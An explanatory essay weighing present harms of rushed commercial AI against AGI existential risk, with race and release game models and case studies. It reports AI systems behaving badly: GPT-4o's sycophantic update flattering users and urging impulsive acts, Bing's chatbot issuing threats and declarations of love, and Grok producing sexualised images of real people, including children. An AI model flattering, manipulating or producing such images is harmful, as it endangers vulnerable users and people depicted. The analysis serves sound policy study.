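# Should the present harms of hasty commercial AI come before the risk from AGI?

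## The argument, and what "short-term" and "long-term" mean

Researchers and campaigners who worry about artificial intelligence disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some study the AI that companies and governments already use, such as software that screens benefit claims or chatbots that answer health questions. They argue that firms rush these products into use for profit, with little regard for the societies and cultures they enter, and that the resulting harm should take priority over any future disaster. Others worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They fear that people could lose control of such a system, perhaps permanently. Near-term priority is the view that the social harms of AI now in use, or soon to be, should take priority over the risk from AGI.

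Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the dispute as a struggle over attention, preparedness and funding, and they think it increasingly shapes which risks governments and firms address. The two sides are usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety", but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) that both names mislead. Concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the people police stop because of it.

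### AGI, existential risk and longtermism

AGI has no agreed definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain that the term is vague and its criteria keep shifting. They propose defining it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score gives equal weight to ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and vision, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. The score excludes physical skills and specialised, economically valuable know-how.

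Company leaders use the term "AGI" more loosely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that the meaning has slipped since the term spread beyond technical papers. Depending on the definition, AGI may already be on sale or still be years away.

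The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013). An existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A permanent tyranny would qualify even if everyone survived. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover.

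Longtermism gives existential risk much of its moral weight. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. By "long-term" they mean thousands or even millions of years, whereas ordinary long-range planning on climate or poverty covers decades or perhaps a century. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more demanding version, strong longtermism. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of their paper explains it as the view that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future.

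Critics tend to criticize the strong version of longtermism. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. The position paper, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, rejects that idea but accepts that future people matter. Fear of AGI does not depend on either version, though. If a system killed everyone in 2030, nearly all the dead would be people alive today, so it would be a disaster even without counting future generations.

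### How the dispute arose

The disagreement goes back to the early decades of the field. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the sides "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that might one day transform the world. Baum traces futurism to I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, early researchers who expected human-level machines soon. Good warned in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would leave human intelligence far behind. Human-level machines did not arrive as soon as they had expected. Baum dates presentism from the lean period that followed, known as the AI winter, when most researchers turned to narrow, practical tasks and some came to think that talk of human-level machines would make them lose respectability.

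Baum describes two kinds of futurists. Some simply want to build a general intelligence. The others argue that because every life counts equally and future lives may far outnumber present ones, lasting effects matter most. Baum notes the irony that these futurists use the principle of equality to set aside racial bias in criminal sentencing, when people who object to that bias appeal to the same principle.

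In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a warning from Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell brought serious attention to the futurist case. Brookings, the American think tank, cites the warning as a forerunner of the open letters of 2023. Presentists soon objected. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that it distracted people from the sexism and racism that engineers were building into everyday software. "Long-term" was then a fair name for the futurists' concern. Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even those who were worried accepted that superintelligent machines might be decades or centuries away.

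The dispute became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Over 30,000 people signed it, but researchers who work on present harms objected that it focused on speculative harms. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, began to warn publicly of its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that the risks experts had described for years were "real and here now".

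On 30 May, Hinton, fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, also called it crucial to address the harm people already feel (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. In June, a *Nature* editorial went further, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

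Some writers saw no need to choose. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, and the philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, wanted both kinds of harm on the agenda. Price accused the *Nature* editors of forgetting an elementary rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Two organisations took opposing positions in 2025. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it narrowed its new work to AGI. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* justifies the change by arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that few people have worked on the risks, and that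 laws and norms are not yet settled. In September, AlgorithmWatch published its position paper, in which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write that they take long-term risks seriously but refuse to make AGI the sole focus. They point to work such as testing chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland.

Open hostility among researchers is rarer than these exchanges suggest, and the two fields mostly work apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers from both fields, had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright. "Disengaged" sounds harsher than what they measured, since it also covers papers such as one on fair lending that has no reason to mention AGI. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller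 (2025) found that 83.1% of the collaborations between authors stayed inside one field, across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences.

### The near-term argument in five premises

Advocates of near-term priority seldom lay out their whole case at once. Assembled from what they write, it runs as follows.

1. Commercial pressure puts AI into use before anyone understands its social effects.
2. The resulting harms are large and already here.
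3. An AGI catastrophe is too uncertain, or too hard to prevent by work done now, to come first.
4. The stakes in the far future do not override the claims of people alive now.
5. Effort is limited, so the two concerns compete.

The opening premise is about hasty deployment, which means putting an AI system into wide use before anyone has adequately studied its effects on the people concerned. Those effects depend on social and cultural factors, meaning the languages, customs, institutions and power relations that determine what a system does to people in a given place. Roytburg and Miller give an economic reason for the haste, which is that profit depends more directly on what a system can do than on restraint. Few futurists would object, and Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure among the concerns that both camps share. A laboratory racing its rivals to AGI faces that pressure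 as much as one racing to sell a chatbot. The premise therefore cannot favour one priority over the other by itself, though it does explain why the harm continues and who might be able to stop it.

On the second premise, hardly anybody denies that the harms exist. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged them on the day of the extinction statement. Lazar and colleagues held that AI was already causing concentrated harm and was sure to worsen inequality. The open question is how large the harms are in total, which can only be judged by comparison with something else.

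Premise 3 combines two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the catastrophe may never happen. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, says that if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe turn out to be weak, the case for longtermism loses some of its force, and immediate harms, poverty and global health gain in relative priority. The second claim is that nobody can do anything useful yet, whatever the danger. That was Ng's point about Mars. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of steps, records a version of this claim, that if the risk is centuries away, action now will hardly affect it, and people nearer the time will be better placed to act. Lazar and colleagues used both claims. They thought that runaway AI would need a scientific advance no one could anticipate, and that work on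 present risks could start at once.

The fourth premise is moral. Longtermists commonly rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the sum includes enough future people, a small chance of extinction can outweigh almost anything. Loi and colleagues object to that arithmetic and hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. But the premise removes only the unborn from the calculation, so the eight billion people now alive still count.

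The fifth premise, the distraction argument, is that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, makes this claim about regulators, the public and researchers. Futurists accept that effort is finite. 80,000 Hours wrote of its own decision that doing the most good means hard choices about what not to work on. The premise is most open to challenge because finite effort does not imply that money or attention for one AI problem is taken from the other.

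### Two conclusions

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The strong conclusion is that present harms are more serious in total than the risk from AGI. The moderate conclusion is that present harms deserve the next unit of effort, such as another million dollars or another year of a researcher's time.

Neither conclusion implies the other. Hinton has said that being replaced as the apex intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but also that people need to confront bias and discrimination urgently because they are happening now. He denies the strong conclusion but could accept the moderate one without contradiction. In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, the scientist Gary Marcus draws an analogy with medicine, where sepsis kills fewer people than cancer but nobody takes that as a reason to stop working on sepsis.

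The gap between the two comes from tractability, which is how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would remove. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI risk is ten times as serious as all present harms together, and that a further million dollars would remove either 1% of the present harms or 0.05% of the AGI risk. If present harms total 1 unit, spending the money on them prevents 0.01 units, while spending it on AGI risk prevents 0.005. Present harms then have the better claim to the money, even though they are the lesser problem. AGI risk would have the better claim if the same money could remove more than 0.1% of it.

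The strong and moderate conclusions therefore depend on different premises. The strong conclusion requires that the present harms be large and the AGI risk small, or else that future people count for little. It doesn't require that an AGI catastrophe be impossible to prevent, since a problem is no less serious for being hopeless, or that the two problems compete for resources. The moderate conclusion can hold even if AGI is the greater danger, but it depends on how tractable the problems are and on our having to choose between them.

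Most published arguments for near-term priority support the moderate conclusion. Lazar and colleagues called other AI risks "as important" and much more urgent, which is a claim about what to do next. The strong conclusion fits better with dismissing existential risk from AI outright, as Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, did when she called it a ghost story. 80,000 Hours also considers where the next unit of effort should go, but it argues for prioritizing AGI risk on the grounds that little work on it exists and the window of opportunity is closing.

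### Four dimensions in two words

Both camps describe their difference in terms of time, but "short-term" and "long-term" describe it poorly. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed the definitions in use and found that writers switched criteria between the two terms. In one guide to AI policy, an issue was near-term if society was grappling with it today, and long-term if it would arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI was far more advanced. An issue can meet both definitions, because the first depends on dates and the second on technology.

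Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four things that the two words mix up:

- Capabilities: whether to study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study effects that researchers understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to put the very large ones first.

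Each dimension is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity, they suggest, have more to do with why a researcher picks one problem over another. The dimensions overlap somewhat, since anyone who wants to study the largest possible effects will probably have to accept speculation.

Three imagined cases show how far the dimensions can come apart.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
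|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased benefits system whose effects last generations | Current, perhaps quite simple | Start at once, last for generations | High for the first losses, lower for later ones | Ruinous for the families it hits, limited in number |
| AGI built within three years | Far more advanced | Start within three years, might never end | Low | Possibly all of humanity |
| A current chatbot used by a billion people | Current | Start at once, duration unknown | High for some errors, low for cultural effects | Often slight for each person, vast in number |

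Suppose software at a welfare agency wrongly flags families from one ethnic minority as likely frauds. They lose their payments and fall into debt, their children leave school early, and their grandchildren grow up poorer than they would have. A presentist would readily count this as a present harm, yet a good part of it falls on people who are not born when the software makes its mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers who conflate capabilities and impacts may neglect the question of whether injustice from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences. The case also shows the danger of relying too heavily on premise 4, because if future people have no claim at all, the harm to the grandchildren does not count.

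The futurists' case, AGI within three years, is the nearer of the two by the calendar. The timing is speculative: 80,000 Hours considers AGI more likely between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above one half. Olle Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies lie with the safety side, proposes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) to stop using the term "long-term" for AGI risk. He thinks it is confusing to use the word for an event that many leading experts consider possible this decade.

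The extremity of a chatbot's harms can mean how many people they reach or how badly they hurt each person. If a chatbot has a billion users, a fault that injures one in a thousand injures a million people. Some of a chatbot's effects are easy to check, such as wrong answers about medicine. Others are as speculative as much of what futurists discuss, because no generation has yet grown up with such a product.

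Marcus distinguished AI risk from AGI risk with this sort of system in mind. Marcus did not think language models were close to AGI, but still worried about what the essay calls "Mediocre AI": unreliable software with huge numbers of users and growing access to other programs and to people. On this view, power matters more than intelligence, and power often depends on access. For example, a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Marcus's examples range from fraud to AI-assisted terrorism that sets off a nuclear war, so present-day AI poses risks at both ends of the extremity scale. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* later makes a similar argument, that the first society-wide risks come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

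These cases don't divide into two camps by date, and the history of the dispute gives a further reason to doubt that they ever did. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman machines any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed they were imminent. Since then many forecasts have shortened from decades to years, and now the futurists cite timing to support their case. If the critics' real objection had been that AGI was far off, these shorter forecasts should have persuaded more of them. Instead, in a 2025 paper, AlgorithmWatch objects that people treat AGI as inevitable and attach precise numbers to guesses. Timing still matters somewhat, because anyone who thinks AGI is far off will also tend to doubt that work done now can help.

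The camps are easier to tell apart by the capabilities they study, though that boundary is shifting as the systems on sale grow more general and executives declare that AGI has arrived. Impacts hardly separate them, since both camps care about lasting effects. Bristow and colleagues find that both fear design flaws built in today will be hard to reverse later. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, similarly argues that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, cites Prunkl and Whittlestone's caution about the older labels, uses "proximate" and "structural" safety instead, and treats the two as complementary.

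That leaves certainty and extremity, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between the two drives much of the division. Presentists give more weight to harm that someone can document, and futurists to the worst that might happen. The underlying disagreements are about both facts and values. The main factual one is how likely people are to build a system they cannot control, which Bristow and colleagues regard as arguably one of the root differences. As an example of a difference in values, a researcher who believes the worst-off should be helped first has reason to work on the benefits system whatever the odds of catastrophe. A colleague who works on it only because those odds seem negligible would have to reconsider if they turned out to be one in ten.

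## Why competition for profit brings AI to market early

The near-term argument starts from the premise that commercial pressure puts AI into use before anyone understands its social effects. This happens even if nobody in the firm is reckless, as long as early products earn more, other people bear most of the damage, and much of it appears only once a great many people use the product.

Early products earn more because users who settle on one tend to stay, and investors follow the users. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch in late 2022, faster than any technology before it. *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that this success set off an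 AI boom and put OpenAI into direct competition with companies like Google. Experts on AI risk surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* placed "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe risks.

Firms would be less tempted to release AI early if they paid for all the resulting harm, but they usually pay for only part of it. Economists call the rest an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks* (Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey, 2022) lists five conditions that together raise the risk to society: AI systems are powerful but hard to notice in use, the public knows little about them, organisations deploy them quickly and at scale, regulation lags behind, and published principles for trustworthy AI are often not put into practice.

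Their account predates ChatGPT, but it helps explain why firms so seldom face consequences for the harm their AI causes. Curtis and colleagues surveyed over 6,000 people in five Western countries and found that 75% used social media, while only 41% knew that it relied on AI. People who don't know that software made a decision about them can hardly complain about it, sue over it or switch to a competitor. Ethics frameworks may even make this worse, because they give the impression that someone is managing the risks when often nobody is.

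Harm can also be hard to find in time. Suppose a fault injures one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including a victim, but among 500 million users the fault injures 50,000. Other effects appear only when many people use a product. Gans points out that a new social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term but change how people behave once everyone is using it.

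### A game with two firms

A small game with invented figures shows how these pressures combine. Two firms share a market worth 100, and each can either test its product properly or rush it out. If both test, each earns 50. If only one rushes, it earns 70 and its rival earns 30. If both rush, neither gets a lead and each earns 50. Each rushed release causes 60 of harm. The firm responsible bears 10 of that through refunds, lawsuits or lost reputation, and outsiders bear the other 50.

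What one firm has left after paying its share of the harm depends on both choices:

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | 30 |
| Firm rushes | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

A firm earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. It earns 60 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 40 instead of 30 if the rival rushes. So both firms rush and earn 40 each, though they would have earned 50 each if both had tested. Outsiders lose 100 when both rush, which leaves firms and outsiders together 20 worse off than with no market at all, whereas they would be 100 better off if both firms tested.

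If the firm bears a larger share of the harm, *h*, then rushing leaves it with 70 − *h* and testing leaves it with 50 when its rival tests. When its rival rushes, the figures are 50 − *h* and 30. In both cases, testing is more profitable once *h* is more than 20, which is only a third of the total harm. One way to raise the firm's share is to make firms liable for damage, and Gans argues in separate work that liability often works better than restrictions on a product before its release.

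The threshold of 20 depends only on the market share at stake, not on how much outsiders are harmed. If each rushed release did 600 of harm and the firm still bore only 10, it would rush anyway. Doubt about whether the harm will happen also makes rushing more likely. A firm that would bear the full 60, but sees only a one-in-four chance of harm, expects to lose 15, which is below the threshold, so it rushes too.

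### Racing to build the first powerful AI

People who worry about AGI have long had their own version of this argument. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams may also dislike one another, and their enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

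Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capabilities range from 0 to μ. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or at full safety (*s* = 1) if the formula gives more than 1.

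With μ at 1, two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each of the two learns how capable it is, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risk.

Unlike the firms in the release game, these teams suffer the disaster themselves, and they still cut corners. Making a firm pay for its damage may therefore not stop it from cutting corners if losing the race seems as bad as the damage. The percentages depend on a race with a single winner and a single decisive disaster. The chatbot market has had neither, so they are not forecasts.

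People also disagree about whether one company can slow down on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promises to pause even if its rivals did not. It was still drawing criticism for this in November. The claim that Anthropic made the decision to keep up with its competitors is an inference.

The two models only partly support the usual defence of such a retreat, that a lone pause achieves nothing because a less careful rival takes the lead. In the release game, a firm that tests while its rival rushes gives up 10 but spares outsiders 50 of harm. In the race between teams that know nothing about capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from two thirds to a half if one of three bitter enemies drops out. However, Armstrong and colleagues treat the teams as equally willing to cut corners. If the most careful team dropped out, the risk could go up.

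### How fast a risky technology should spread

Early release is a fault only if a later release would have been better, and economists disagree about when that is true. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy that can switch, industry by industry, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some industries may then be unable to switch back. For example, schools may be unable to get rid of ChatGPT even after it becomes clear that it harms learning.

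In the model, each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. An industry should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster strikes, times the chance that the industry is stuck with the technology, times the value of all the later output lost and damage done.

Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with a 20% chance of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. Under these assumptions, it is best to take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere, slowly at first and faster later. If the technology improves more quickly, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because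 they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, and that a short delay matters little when so much growth lies ahead.

Firms that bear only part of the damage switch too early, as in the release game, and may also switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so an industry that ought to wait longest may be among the first to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that these results depend on their assumptions. For instance, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner when the possible damage is small compared with the output.

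Gans disputes the assumption that people learn about harms simply by waiting. During a delay, they can discover some harms by testing the product in a laboratory, but they learn nothing about harms that appear only in use.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a product brings benefits of 1 a year but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 a year, and that only a year of full use will show whether it does. Over one year, the release does more harm than good on average, with a value of 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2. If people can then keep a safe product and withdraw a harmful one, the second year is worth 0.6 on average, which brings the two-year total to +0.4. If nobody can withdraw the product, a harmful one does net damage of 2 in the second year, and the average total drops to −0.4.

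The case for early release is strong when tests can't find the harm and people can undo the release. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit medicines and building materials better than AI that interacts with human behaviour. If an AGI permanently escaped human control, nobody could undo the release or use the lesson. People might still learn from incidents with weaker systems, but Gans's argument mainly supports the early release of products whose worst effects people can survive and reverse.

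### Three launches

The chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, which ran on OpenAI's technology, is an early example of learning through use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall that in long conversations soon after its release, it produced threats and declarations of love for a *New York Times* columnist. OpenAI staff then discussed how such models might manipulate people.

Two years later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, in the last stage of training, the company scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score.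 OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users. It now says this was "the wrong call".

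OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This case partly supports Gans. Within days, wide use exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company could withdraw the update. But a laboratory test could also have found it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. The small trial with real users missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the responses, and people like flattery.

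The withdrawal was also less complete than it seems. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was live for only a few days, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. But they do reveal a gap in the argument for learning through use, because a company may learn little about a harm it isn't looking for, even when hundreds of millions of people use its product. OpenAI's investigators were looking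 for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

ChatGPT's sycophancy affected its own users, but Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, often harmed people who had never used it. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter photos of real people by typing a short request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes users undressing children in pictures and putting them in sexual positions. Vergnolle cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

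Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January X had announced measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. That morning, according to reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear. Taylor Wessing also quotes a defence of Grok that blames unexpected results on "adversarial hacking" of prompts. This is hard to reconcile with Vergnolle's account, in which a few words and a picture were enough. Although X could change the software in days, it couldn't recall images that people had already copied and shared.

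Whether X had looked into the danger beforehand is still in question. Ofcom set out to examine whether the company had updated its risk assessment before significantly changing its service. The European Union began a similar inquiry on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). In early December Vergnolle still considered the Commission's case undecided.

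### What is known about motive

The evidence that these launches went wrong is much stronger than the evidence of why the companies went ahead. OpenAI admits that in April 2025 it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to the new version every day, and the rate of return had by then become an important measure of success. OpenAI says that people return to a product because it is useful.

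The clearest evidence of competitive pressure dates from six months after the launch. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, which four employees described to the reporters. Turley wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The message strongly suggests that competition was shaping product decisions by October, but it can't establish the reasons for the April launch.

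A more serious charge is that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, but filing a lawsuit doesn't prove its claims. The regulators' announcements about Grok concern what X did to assess and limit the risks, and don't establish a motive.

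Premise 1 can hold despite this uncertainty. In the release game, a firm rushes because of what it stands to gain and lose, even if its managers sincerely believe that the product is good for people. Proof of a cynical motive would matter more in a court case than in the argument about priorities.

### Objections to slowing down

Delaying a release can also harm people. The release game unrealistically assumes that the public gains nothing from getting a product early. Gans cites studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience. Gans also reports that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a legal development that threatened to extend product liability. If each early release brought the public 70 of benefit and 60 of harm, a rule that made firms wait would leave people worse off.

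Acemoglu and Lensman arguably understate the harm of delay. An economy can make up for delayed output later, but a patient who dies while waiting for a better diagnosis gains nothing from the growth that follows. This is a good reason not to hold back a useful medical tool for decades, but it hardly justifies skipping a few weeks of tests on a chatbot's personality. If OpenAI had held back the April update, its users would have kept using the existing version of GPT-4o.

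Another objection is that bad releases hurt firms commercially, so firms already have enough reason to be careful. The objection has some merit. OpenAI's most vocal users hated the April update, and the company withdrew it within days. In the survey by Curtis and colleagues, 57–66% of people said they would be more willing to use AI with safeguards such as regular independent reviews, so caution may have some commercial value.

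But customers don't always punish a company for a harmful feature. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to give them a friendlier chatbot again. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, although only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. The market gives even less protection to people who aren't customers, such as a child whose photo a stranger gives to Grok, because they have no subscription to cancel.

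Finally, governments rush too, though not for profit. Curtis and colleagues note that public bodies increasingly use AI, often bought from commercial suppliers, and that one supplier's product may spread to many agencies. Its mistakes can affect millions of people, who may have little or no chance to opt out of an essential service. A welfare agency has no competitors, but it may rush to cut its budget or please a minister, and the families it wrongly accuses of fraud suffer most of the harm. The premise is therefore too narrow if it blames profit alone, because agencies and companies can both release a system too early when the people who make the decision won't suffer from its mistakes.

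## What is lost when social and cultural conditions are neglected

A rushed release leaves little time to find out how a product will affect people whose language, laws and customs differ from its makers'. Neglecting social and cultural factors means either putting a system into use without finding out how they will change its effects in a given place, or finding out and doing nothing about it.

Neglecting social conditions can cause harm even when a system does what its designers specified and nobody deliberately misuses it. Suppose a clinic buys software that sends appointment reminders by text message. In a village where several families share one phone, a reminder reveals to a woman's neighbours that she is pregnant. The software worked correctly and nobody meant any harm, but the clinic never asked who would read the messages. The same software would have caused no trouble in a city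 where every adult has a phone.

### Five ways to overlook the setting

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains why competent engineers miss social conditions. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and leave out the world around it. This makes software easy to reuse, but whether its results are fair depends on courts, employers and families outside the box. The paper describes five "traps" that follow from this habit. Many of its examples come from software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial.

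The framing trap is to assess too little of the system that produces a decision. The court software only advises a judge, who may ignore it. Suppose it recommends jail for 20 out of every 100 defendants in each of two ethnic groups, which looks even-handed. If the judge follows those recommendations but jails 10 more out of every 100 from one group, the real figures are 20 and 30, and no test of the software alone would reveal the difference.

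Engineers fall into the portability trap when they move a system to a place it was not designed for. Light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people there metered and paid for electricity.

The formalism trap is to treat fairness as something a formula can settle. Journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, had unequal error rates across groups. Its makers replied that it was fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics can't determine which measure matters more, because that depends on what happens to people when the score is wrong. In court, a wrong score may keep someone locked up.

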